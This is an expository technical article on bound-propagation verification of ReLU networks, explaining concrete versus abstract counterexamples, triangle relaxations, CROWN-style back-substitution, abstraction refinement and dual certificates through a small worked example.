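# Concrete and abstract counterexamples in bound-propagation verification of neural networks

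## What does a bound-propagation verifier compute?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has some property for every input in a given set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that no one can define mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat, so proofs usually aim at narrower properties. One is robustness, which means that a small change to an image should not change its label. Another is that an aircraft collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn if an intruder approaches from the left.

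The leading verifiers today rely on bound propagation. They replace the network with a simpler, looser version that allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, then compute guaranteed bounds on that version's output. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove that the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier may have found a concrete counterexample, which is an actual input that violates the property, or only an abstract counterexample, which is a set of values inside the network that the looser version allows but the real network may never produce. Judging how useful an abstract counterexample is requires knowing the calculation that produced it.

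### The graph and the margin

A computation graph represents the network as nodes joined by operations, with arrows from each operation's inputs to its output and no loops. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use the toy example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which multiplies x by 2, subtracts 1, applies ReLU and adds 3. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its input is called the pre-activation and its output is called the activation. A ReLU is "on" when its pre-activation is positive and "off" when it is negative.

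Network A is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$
$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Each input may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. These intervals, one per input, form an input box. (For an image, the box would typically let every pixel move a little from its original value.) The property is that y stays below 2.5.

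Verifiers turn a property into a margin, a number computed from the output that is positive exactly when the property holds. Here the margin is m = 2.5 − y. For a classifier, it would be the score of the right label minus the score of a rival label, with one margin for each rival. The margin is another node in the graph. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a tool that appends the property to the network as a final linear layer. The verifier must then determine whether the smallest margin over the whole box is above zero.

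The property holds for Network A. With both ReLUs on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only one on, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, also at most 2, and with both off, y is 0. The true maximum of y is therefore 2, and the least margin is 0.5. A network with thousands of ReLUs has too many on/off patterns to check individually, so verifiers compute bounds instead.

A run ends with the verdict proved, refuted or undecided, which the α,β-CROWN tool described in Li and colleagues' tutorial prints as "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A verdict of "refuted" requires an actual input on which the real network breaks the property. According to Li and colleagues, the tool usually starts by searching for such an input with projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradients towards smaller margins while staying inside the box. It computes bounds only if this search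 fails. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a violation, the verdict is "undecided".

### Three bounds on Network A

Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, pushes a range of values forward through the graph one node at a time. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a linear layer. The lower end of the result is computed from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and the upper end is computed the opposite way. In Network A, this puts both z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2]. Applying ReLU to both ends puts h₁ and h₂ in [0, 2]. Adding them gives y at most 4, so the margin is at least −1.5.

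The true maximum is 2, half the computed value of 4. z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so no input makes both equal 2. The calculation allows this combination because it treats the two ranges separately.

The triangle relaxation keeps all the linear relations between nodes and loosens only the ReLUs. It needs bounds l and u on each pre-activation z. If l is zero or more, the ReLU is always on and h = z. If u is zero or less, it is always off and h = 0. Those cases are exact. A ReLU whose bounds lie on either side of zero is unstable, and for it the relaxation has three inequalities:

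$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

Together, the linear bounds on the ReLU enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The real ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The rest of the triangle is slack, which is greatest at z = 0, where the true activation is 0 but the top line allows values up to −ul/(u − l). Tighter bounds on z shrink the triangle.

Ehlers introduced this approximation for the tool Planet in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes it as the convex hull of each non-linearity treated independently. For a single ReLU, the relaxation is therefore the smallest convex region that contains it, but it does not account for the joint behavior of two ReLUs.

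In Network A, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the top line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Since every constraint is now linear, finding the largest y is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that off-the-shelf solvers handle. Adding the two top lines gives the answer without a solver:

$$y \le \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The program reaches 3 with a combination of activations that no real run of the network produces. The margin bound is −0.5, which is better than −1.5 but still below zero.

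Back-substitution gets there without solving a program at all. It starts at the margin, m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and replaces each ReLU by a single line. The sign of the coefficient decides which line. To keep a lower bound valid, an activation with a positive coefficient gets a line below the ReLU, and one with a negative coefficient gets the line above. Both coefficients here are −1, so both neurons get z/2 + 1:

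$$m \ge 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - \tfrac{z_1 + z_2}{2} = 0.5 - x_1$$

In the last step x₂ cancels, which captures the dependence that interval arithmetic lost. A linear function on a box takes its minimum at a corner where each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper end and each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower end. Setting x₁ = 1 gives a bound of −0.5. The equivalent bound on the output is again y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≤ 3.

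In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the same substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. It needs l and u for each unstable ReLU before it can bound that ReLU with a line. It can get them from interval arithmetic or from a separate back-substitution that treats the neuron as the output, which takes more computation but usually gives tighter values. Network A's pre-activations are linear in the inputs, so interval arithmetic already gives their exact bounds.

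The lower line for an unstable ReLU, h ≥ αz, is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. The choice of α can matter a lot. For a lower bound on y itself, α = 1 at both neurons gives y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. But the bound on Network A's margin uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed, so no choice of α raises its lower bound of −0.5.

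The linear program and back-substitution agree here partly by luck. Every line that back-substitution uses is either a side of the triangle or a weighted average of the two lower sides, so with the same l and u the linear program's bounds are never looser, and in deeper networks they can be tighter. But back-substitution is faster. Li and colleagues put its running time at about that of an ordinary backward gradient pass.

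### What the sign of the bound settles

A lower bound on the margin is never greater than the smallest margin the real network reaches on the box. If the bound is positive, so is the smallest margin, and the property holds on the whole box. If the bound is zero or negative, the smallest margin may or may not be positive, so the bound is not enough to determine whether the property holds. Changing the threshold in Network A's property shows this.

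| Property | True least margin | Interval bound | Triangle or back-substitution bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| y below 1.5 (false) | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| y below 2.5 (true) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| y below 3.5 (true) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| y below 4.5 (true) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The value −1.5 appears once for a true property and once for a false one. The ambiguity remains even with a single method, since the triangle bound is negative both at 1.5, where the property fails, and at 2.5, where it holds. A negative bound depends on both how close the network comes to a violation and how loose the relaxation is, and the two can't be separated using the bound alone.

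A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved. Bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic because every real run of the network satisfies the relaxation, so the minimum over the relaxation cannot be higher than the real minimum. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other state-of-the-art tools, computes in floating point, and that its guarantees hold only up to rounding. Programs also have bugs, and a wrong "proved" is hard to catch when nobody knows of an input that violates the property. The yearly competition VNN-COMP therefore includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that its designers planted violations in some of the problems, in places where gradient search has trouble finding them. The competition also penalizes errors heavily: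 it awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 points for a wrong one.

A complete verifier always reaches a verdict, given enough time. None of the three calculations above is complete. Interval arithmetic, for example, would return −1.5 on Network A however often one ran it. Complete verification is likely to be slow. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) recall that finding the smallest input change that fools a ReLU network is NP-complete, and that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. Hardware and algorithms have improved enormously since, but complete verifiers can still run out of time. In tests reported by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers. It left 2,994 undecided,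 including about one in seven of the problems on the worst classifier.

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. If the bound on the whole problem is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem in two, computes a new bound for each half, drops any half whose bound is positive, and keeps splitting the rest. A split can cut the input box, for instance across its widest side, or it can fix an unstable ReLU as on in one half and off in the other, which makes the neuron linear in each half and removes its triangle. Two splits are enough to prove Network A's property. With n unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and once a pattern fixes every ReLU, a linear program gives the exact least margin for it. In practice, the verifier has to drop most halves long before every ReLU is fixed. The α,β-CROWN team cites Bunel and colleagues' *A Unified View of Piecewise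 Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) for the technique.

### From CROWN to the tools of 2026

Back-substitution is known as both CROWN and DeepPoly because two groups arrived at it. Zhang and colleagues published CROWN in 2018 as a generalisation of Fast-Lin, which required each neuron's upper and lower lines to have the same slope. CROWN let the slopes differ and also covered activation functions other than ReLU. It computed a guaranteed bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Singh and colleagues followed in 2019 with DeepPoly, which came from program analysis. LeCates and Wu treat the two analyses as equivalent.

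The next two steps made the method work inside branch and bound. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), tunes the lower slopes by gradient steps and bounds many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). But plain bound propagation cannot fully use the constraint that a split adds when it fixes a neuron as on or off, so verifiers had been using slow linear-programming solvers for that part. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) encoded the splits through further tunable parameters, β, and reported that this was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP that year.

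α,β-CROWN still ranked first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). NeuralSAT runs on the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN. In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first again, with 2,344.0 points in the main track. Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the year before, use GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

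The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that searches for violations by projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. On the main track, its gradient search found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% of the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. Its bounds without splitting produced 544 proofs, about 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and gave 14 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

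## What separates a concrete counterexample from an abstract one?

The triangle relaxation's bound of −0.5 on Network A's margin comes from a particular set of node values in which y equals 3. These values are an abstract counterexample to the property that y stays below 2.5. To judge whether they are any evidence against the property, we need to know how they differ from a real run of the network.

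### Two sets of node values

Let v be a list of values, one for each node of the computation graph. For Network A, v = (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, h₁, h₂, y). Running the real network on an input fills in the whole list, so each input in the box has exactly one such list. Together these lists form the exact set E:

$$E = \{\, v : x \in B,\ \text{every affine equation holds},\ h_i = \max(0, z_i)\ \text{for every ReLU } i \,\}$$

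Here B is the input box. An affine equation sets a node to a weighted sum of earlier nodes plus a constant, as in z₁ = x₁ + x₂ or y = h₁ + h₂. For each unstable ReLU, the triangle relaxation loosens the last condition, requiring only that (zᵢ, hᵢ) lie in the triangle. The resulting set, R, contains every list in E.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, treats this inclusion, E ⊆ R, as an invariant that every step of a verifier has to preserve, whether the step adds constraints or splits the problem. If m(v) is the margin, the two kinds of counterexample are:

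$$\text{concrete: } v \in E \text{ and } m(v) \le 0 \qquad\qquad \text{abstract: } v \in R \text{ and } m(v) \le 0$$

The input alone is enough to specify a concrete counterexample, because running the network on it gives the rest of the list. Specifying an abstract counterexample takes the full list, because R usually contains many lists with the same input. For example, at x = (1, 0), both pre-activations in Network A are 1, so the real network has h = (1, 1) and y = 2. The relaxation allows each activation to be anything from 1 to 1.5, so y can be anything from 2 to 3.

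The relaxation's upper bound on y is x₁ + 2, which is at least 2.5 whenever x₁ is at least 0.5. Every input in that quarter of the input box is therefore part of an abstract counterexample, even though no input in the box violates the property.

Since E lies inside R, a concrete counterexample with its node values filled in is also an abstract one. The reverse need not hold.

### Residuals and violated neurons

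The quickest way for a verifier to test an abstract counterexample is to run its input part, called the candidate input, through the real network and ignore the other values. If the real margin at that input is zero or less, the candidate is a concrete counterexample and the verifier returns "refuted". Otherwise, the abstract counterexample is spurious.

The other values show where the list departs from a real run. The residual at neuron i is the distance between its activation in the list and the activation that a real ReLU would compute from the same pre-activation:

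$$r_i = |\,h_i - \max(0, z_i)\,|$$

A neuron is violated if its residual is positive, and Gokavarapu calls these neurons the violation set. Stable neurons are never violated, because the relaxation is exact for them.

A residual measures only the error introduced at its own neuron. Suppose Network A had another ReLU with pre-activation z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1, which lies between −1 and 2 under the relaxation. If h₁ and h₂ are both 1.5, then z₃ is 2. The triangle narrows to a point at its upper end, so h₃ must also be 2 and the residual is zero. But the real network at x = (1, 0) has h₁ = h₂ = 1, which makes h₃ equal to 1. The relaxed value of 2 is wrong because of errors earlier in the network.

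If every residual is zero and every affine equation holds, however, nothing is left to go wrong. The proof takes two lines:

1. The list satisfies the box constraint, every affine equation and hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ) at every ReLU, so it is in E.
2. Its margin is zero or less, so its input is a concrete counterexample.

One branch of Gokavarapu's pseudocode can be reached only through numerical error in the solver. The algorithm searches for an assignment that breaks the property, then runs the network on that assignment's input. If the output satisfies the property, the algorithm computes the violation set and takes a separate branch if that set is empty. Gokavarapu describes this case as a real run that is not a counterexample. But the search keeps all the affine equations and returns only assignments that break the property, so in exact arithmetic any real run it returns must be a counterexample.

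### Broken activation links and broken affine links

The triangle relaxation and interval arithmetic both fail to prove Network A's property, but their impossible values have different sources. The solution to the triangle relaxation's linear program includes a value for every node, so the comparison is straightforward.

| | Triangle relaxation | Interval arithmetic | Real network at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
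| Input x | (1, 0) | no single input | (1, 0) |
| Pre-activations z | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Activations h | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Residuals | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Output y | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Margin 2.5 − y | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

In the triangle column, every affine equation holds. The pre-activations are 1 + 0 and 1 − 0, and the output is 1.5 + 1.5. The ReLU equation fails at both neurons, since a real ReLU turns 1 into 1 and the column has 1.5. The output adds the two activations with weight 1, so the two residuals of 0.5 account for the whole difference between the column's output of 3 and the real output of 2.

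This solution is not unique, since every input with x₁ = 1 allows y = 3 under the relaxation, and a solver may return any of them. At x = (1, 1), for example, the pre-activations are (2, 0) and the activations are (2, 1), so the residuals are 0 and 1. They still add up to 1, but now only the second neuron violates its ReLU constraint. A neuron can therefore satisfy its constraint in one abstract counterexample and violate it in another with the same margin.

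Gokavarapu proves that imposing the exact ReLU on any violated neuron eliminates the abstract counterexample. This follows from the definition, since a positive residual means the pair (z, h) is off the ReLU's graph. Eliminating the counterexample does not guarantee a better bound. In Network A, making the first neuron exact eliminates the solution at (1, 0) but not the one at (1, 1), where y is still 3.

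In the interval column, both ReLUs are correct, but no allowed input produces the pre-activations. Solving the two affine equations for z = (2, 2) gives x = (2, 0), which is outside the box. Because interval arithmetic drops the equations between nodes, its relaxation allows h = (2, 2) alongside any input in the box. A verifier could pick one of those inputs and run it, but the assignment gives no reason to choose one over another. The two-line proof has to assume the affine equations because the interval assignment has zero residuals but is not a concrete counterexample.

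Some verifiers are designed to break these links. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, a tool that deletes the incoming edges of selected neurons and treats those neurons as extra inputs, free to take any value within bounds computed beforehand. Neurons that no longer lead to the output are removed, which makes the problem smaller. In the paper's toy example, the input x lies between −1 and 1, a hidden neuron always equals x, and the output is always 0. Once that neuron can vary independently of x, the output can reach 2.

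Counterexamples from CNN-Abs still include a candidate input, because the smaller problem keeps the original inputs. The tool discards the values of the extra inputs and runs the rest through the real network. A counterexample with broken affine links can therefore still provide a useful candidate, depending on how much of the connection to the input remains.

### An impossible assignment with a real violation

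If Network A's property instead requires y to stay below 1.8, the margin becomes 1.8 − y, but the relaxation and the largest y it allows stay the same. The linear program can return the same assignment, with x = (1, 0), activations of 1.5 and y = 3. Its margin is now −1.2, and both residuals are still 0.5.

The real network gives y = 2 at that input, so the real margin is −0.2. The candidate is therefore a concrete counterexample, even though the assignment it came from is impossible. Positive residuals show that a list of values is not a real run of the network, but its input may still violate the property.

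Suppose the property is that y stays below t. For this assignment, the abstract margin is t − 3 and the real margin at the candidate is t − 2. If t is 2 or less, the candidate breaks the property. If t is above 2 but no more than 3, the abstract counterexample is spurious. If t is above 3, the bound is positive and the relaxation proves the property.

More generally, testing a candidate leaves three possible situations:

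| Real network at the candidate | Real network on the whole box | Verdict after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property | Property fails | Refuted |
| Satisfies the property | Property holds | Undecided |
| Satisfies the property | Property fails at another input | Undecided |

The remaining combination is impossible because a candidate in the box cannot violate a property that holds on the whole box. Network A illustrates the first row with a threshold of 1.8 and the second with 2.5. It cannot illustrate the third, because every optimal solution of its linear program has x₁ = 1, and y reaches its true maximum of 2 at all those inputs. Other networks can produce the third case when the relaxation is loosest in a different part of the box from the real violation.

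A verifier that has run the network only on the candidate cannot distinguish the last two rows. In both, the abstract counterexample is spurious, but that does not imply that the property holds. Some authors use "spurious" in a stronger sense. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from a failed DeepPoly analysis and calls a region of the abstraction spurious if it contains no true counterexample. Showing this takes a proof about every input in the region, whereas showing that a candidate is spurious takes one run of the network.

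### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from model checking, which tests hardware and software designs against a specification by exploring their possible states. In their 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call an abstract counterexample spurious if no concrete counterexample corresponds to it.

One example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The property to verify is that the light always eventually turns red again. The abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Since the real light can move from green to yellow, the abstract light can move from "go" to "go". It can therefore leave red and stay in "go" forever, which violates the property, but the real light has no such run.

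The paper's method, usually called CEGAR, first checks the abstract model and tests any counterexample it finds on the real system. If the counterexample is spurious, the method splits an abstract state so that the same counterexample cannot recur, then checks the new model. To choose the state, it finds the shortest prefix of the counterexample that no real run can follow and splits the last state in that prefix. Clarke and colleagues trace the idea of refining a model with counterexamples back to Kurshan's localization reduction, which starts with a few relevant components of a system and adds others as spurious counterexamples turn up.

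In a ReLU network analysed with the triangle relaxation, the nearest equivalent of that stretch ends at the first layer with a violated neuron. All the values before that point match the real run on the candidate input. The analogy is imperfect because an abstract state such as "go" stands for several real states. One abstract sequence can therefore cover many real runs, while a list of node values is a single point. With a threshold of 1.8, no real run matches Network A's abstract counterexample, but its candidate input is still a violation. The usual test for neural networks finds this violation because it keeps only the input and recomputes everything else.

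In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella used the same terms for neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They called a counterexample spurious if the violation occurs in the abstract network but not in the concrete one. Their networks used a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU, and their tool, NeVer, covered the function's curve with boxes of a chosen width. After a spurious counterexample, NeVer made the boxes narrower and tried again.

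Pulina and Tacchella called this refinement "counterexample triggered" because the counterexample started it but did not guide it. The boxes shrank by the same factor whatever the counterexample was. Residuals can guide refinement because they locate the error at particular neurons.

They tested NeVer on a small network that predicts one coordinate of an industrial robot arm's position from its six joint angles. The property required the prediction to stay within a given distance of zero. NeVer proved it for limits of 0.65 and 0.6 metres in one loop each. At 0.575 metres the property still held, but the proof took 11 loops. At 0.55 metres it failed, which took 12 loops to establish, compared with eight at 0.35 metres. The limits closest to the largest output the network could actually produce were the hardest. Network A has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since its relaxation fails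 to settle thresholds just above the true maximum of 2.

More recent papers differ in which object they apply the terms to. Gokavarapu uses "relaxation witness" for a full assignment whose candidate input passes the test. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses "spurious counterexample" for the input point alone. An input does not determine the node values inside a relaxation, so a reader needs to know which object a paper means before comparing residuals. Li, Song and Li also distinguish "dataflow" abstraction, which loosens the numerical constraints on a network, from "structural" abstraction, which changes its architecture.

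### Counterexamples from merged neurons

Structural abstraction can produce spurious counterexamples that have no residuals. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons to build a smaller network whose output is never below the original's on the same input. So if the smaller network's output never exceeds a threshold, neither does the original's.

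Merging arbitrary neurons would not guarantee this, so the method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divides its outgoing edges among them. Each copy's outgoing weights then all have the same sign, and raising its value pushes the final output in only one direction. Copies in the same layer can merge if they share both the sign and the direction. If raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each earlier node and the sum of their outgoing weights. This requires incoming values to be non-negative, as ReLU activations are.

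Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. A single input x between 20 and 21 feeds two ReLUs with weights 10 and 1. The output is three times the first activation plus four times the second:

$$N(x) = 3 \cdot 10x + 4 \cdot x = 34x$$

Merging the two neurons gives an incoming weight of 10, the larger of the two, and an outgoing weight of 3 + 4 = 7, so the smaller network computes 70x. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 800. This holds for the original network, whose largest output is 34 × 21 = 714. But the smaller network gives 1,400 at x = 20, so a verifier checking it returns x = 20 as a counterexample. The original network gives only 680 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

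This counterexample is an input to a smaller network and does not assign values to the original network's nodes. The smaller network actually outputs 1,400 at x = 20, so within that network every affine equation holds and every residual is zero. The two-line proof applies here too, but it proves only that x = 20 is a concrete counterexample for the smaller network.

Finding the source of the error requires running both networks on the same input and comparing them. At x = 20, the merged neuron has the value 200, while the two original neurons have the values 200 and 20, so the merger has exaggerated the second neuron's value. Elboher and colleagues choose which neuron to separate by multiplying the difference between the merged and original values by the change in an incoming weight. In one of their examples, three neurons with values 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with the value 4. Their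 scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the method separates the first.

Elboher and colleagues checked the smaller networks with an existing solver, Marabou. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the completed runs from their preferred starting point ended on networks averaging 268.8 nodes, compared with 310 originally. Replacing Marabou with a bound-propagation verifier could combine the two kinds of error. An abstract counterexample for the merged network might not be a real run of that network, and its candidate input might break the property there without breaking it in the original.

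Cohen and colleagues avoid some spurious counterexamples by adjusting the threshold along with the network. In their example, the merged network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 above the original's for inputs between 20 and 21. To show that the original never exceeds 800, it is enough to show that the merged network never exceeds 1,486. Its largest output is 70 × 21 = 1,470, which proves the property without separating any neurons.

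## How is each kind read out of the verifier's linear program?

A verifier can look for counterexamples by solving a linear program that minimises the margin over all values the triangle relaxation allows. If the minimum is zero or less, the solver's solution is an abstract counterexample, and running its input through the real network shows whether that input is also a concrete counterexample. If the minimum is positive, no abstract counterexample exists, and the solver can supply a short proof of this. The fastest verifiers never call a solver. They can still reconstruct node values from back-substitution, but those values do not always satisfy the triangle relaxation.

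### The program in full

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write out the program for a ReLU network of any depth. Let h⁽⁰⁾ be the input x, and let z⁽ⁱ⁾ and h⁽ⁱ⁾ be the pre-activations and activations of layer i. With L layers, the last of which has no ReLU, the program is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & m = c^\top y + d \\
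\text{subject to}\quad & z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} h^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)} \ \text{for every layer}, \qquad y = z^{(L)} \\
& \underline{x} \le x \le \overline{x} \\
& h_j = z_j \ \text{ if } l_j \ge 0, \qquad h_j = 0 \ \text{ if } u_j \le 0 \\
& h_j \ge 0,\quad h_j \ge z_j,\quad h_j \le \tfrac{u_j}{u_j - l_j}(z_j - l_j) \ \text{ if } l_j < 0 < u_j
\end{aligned}$$

The matrices W and vectors b are the network's weights and constants, and c and d turn the output into the margin. For Network A, the program has seven variables (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, h₁, h₂ and y), three equations, four inequalities for the box and six for the two triangles. The objective is 2.5 − y.

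Salman, Yang and colleagues also include the constraint l ≤ z ≤ u in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. This constraint is redundant for an unstable neuron, because the triangle has no points to the left of l or to the right of u. But the program's tightness depends on l and u, and the tightest values come from solving two more programs for every neuron, one minimising z and one maximising it. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years.

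A classifier with ten labels fails if any of the nine rivals scores at least as high as the right label. Linear constraints cannot express "any of these", so Wong and Kolter solve a separate program for each rival, changing only the objective. The label is safe if all nine minima are positive.

Other properties require only one of several margins to be positive. They fail at inputs where all the margins are zero or less, which a single program can express. For example, x₁ is always either above −0.5 or below 0.5. On Network A's box, the margins x₁ + 0.5 and 0.5 − x₁ can each fall to −0.5, but no input makes both of them zero or less. A program that imposes both conditions therefore has no solution, which proves the property. A verifier that bounds each margin separately, and needs one of the bounds to be positive, has to split the box first. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes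 a check of this kind.

### Reading the primal solution

A solver's primal solution assigns a value to each of the program's variables. The values for x form the candidate input, which is always in the box because the box is one of the constraints. For a classifier, running the real network on the candidate gives every label's score, so a candidate from one rival label's program can violate the property because of a different rival label.

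The verifier can also drop the objective, add m ≤ 0 to the constraints and check only whether a solution exists. Gokavarapu uses this form and tests whatever solution the solver returns. The two forms detect an abstract counterexample in the same cases, but they may return different ones. Suppose Network A's property is that y stays below 1.8. At x = (0, 0), the pre-activations are both 0, and the relaxation allows each activation to be anything from 0 to 1. Activations of 0.9 give y = 1.8 and a margin of zero, so a solver that needs only a feasible point may stop there. The real network gives y = 0 at this input, so the candidate is spurious. Minimising the margin instead forces x₁ to 1, where the real output is 2 and the candidate is concrete.

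When several inputs tie for the minimum, as all inputs with x₁ = 1 do in Network A, the type of solver affects which one it returns. A simplex solver, which moves between vertices of the feasible region, would return x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1. An interior-point solver, which approaches the optimum through the middle of the region, would tend towards x₂ = 0.

### What the dual solution gives

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose variables are weights on the constraints of the first. If inequalities are multiplied by nonnegative weights and added together, the result is another inequality that every point in the relaxation satisfies. Solving the dual finds the weights that give the best bound on the margin.

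For Network A, those weights are 1 on each triangle's top line and 1 on the constraint x₁ ≤ 1:

$$\left(h_1 - \tfrac{z_1}{2}\right) + \left(h_2 - \tfrac{z_2}{2}\right) + x_1 \;\le\; 1 + 1 + 1$$

The equations z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and h₁ + h₂ = y reduce the left side to y, so y is at most 3. If the property is that y stays below 3.5, this proves a margin of at least 0.5. Gokavarapu calls such a list of weights a dual bound certificate. Anyone can check it by multiplying and adding exact fractions, without trusting the solver that found it. Suboptimal weights also give a valid bound, though a weaker one.

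With the feasibility form, the proof is a Farkas certificate, which is a set of weights that adds the constraints up to a contradiction. For the threshold of 3.5, the extra constraint is y ≥ 3.5, or −y ≤ −3.5. Adding it to the inequality y ≤ 3 gives:

$$0 \le -0.5$$

Constraints that imply this have no solution, so there is no abstract counterexample, and therefore no concrete one. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities always has either a solution or a certificate of this kind, but never both. In exact arithmetic, a solver that finishes therefore finds either an abstract counterexample or a proof that none exists.

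The dual solution also gives partial information about the abstract counterexample. By complementary slackness, if a constraint has a positive weight in an optimal dual solution, every optimal primal solution satisfies it with equality. In Network A, both top lines have a positive weight, so both neurons lie on their top lines in every optimal primal solution. A neuron's residual depends on where along the line it lies, which the weights do not determine.

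Wong and Kolter use the dual to avoid calling a solver. They show that one backward pass through the network computes a valid set of weights. The pass resembles a gradient computation but uses a different rule at unstable ReLUs. That rule has a free parameter α between 0 and 1, which is the slope of the lower line in back-substitution. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. Salman and colleagues show that the calculation becomes CROWN if α is chosen by CROWN's rule.

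Back-substitution thus finds a dual solution quickly, but it outputs only a bound, without node values. Salman and colleagues also prove that the best dual bound equals the program's minimum. So if the triangle relaxation contains an abstract counterexample, no choice of slopes will prove the property with the same l and u.

### Candidates without a solver

Back-substitution ends with a linear bound on the margin, m ≥ w·x + b, which is lowest at the corner of the box given by the signs of w:

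$$x_k = \begin{cases} \underline{x}_k & \text{if } w_k \ge 0 \\ \overline{x}_k & \text{if } w_k < 0 \end{cases}$$

Li, Song and Li use this formula to obtain a candidate. For an image, it sets every pixel to one end of its allowed range. If the allowed set were a round ball instead of a box, the candidate would be the point on its surface in the direction of −w. For Network A with a threshold of 2.5, the bound is 0.5 − x₁, so w = (−1, 0). The formula sets x₁ to 1 and, because it treats a zero coefficient as positive, sets x₂ to −1.

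The corner is only an input. To get an abstract counterexample, the verifier has to fill in the other nodes:

1. Start from the corner and compute the first layer's pre-activations exactly.
2. At each stable ReLU, compute the activation exactly. At each unstable ReLU, set the activation to the value of the line that back-substitution used there. If the neuron's coefficient was zero, either line will do.
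3. Compute the next layer's pre-activations from these activations, and continue to the output.

In Network A, the corner (1, −1) gives z = (0, 2). Both neurons use the upper line z/2 + 1, so h = (1, 2), y = 3 and the margin is −0.5, which equals the bound.

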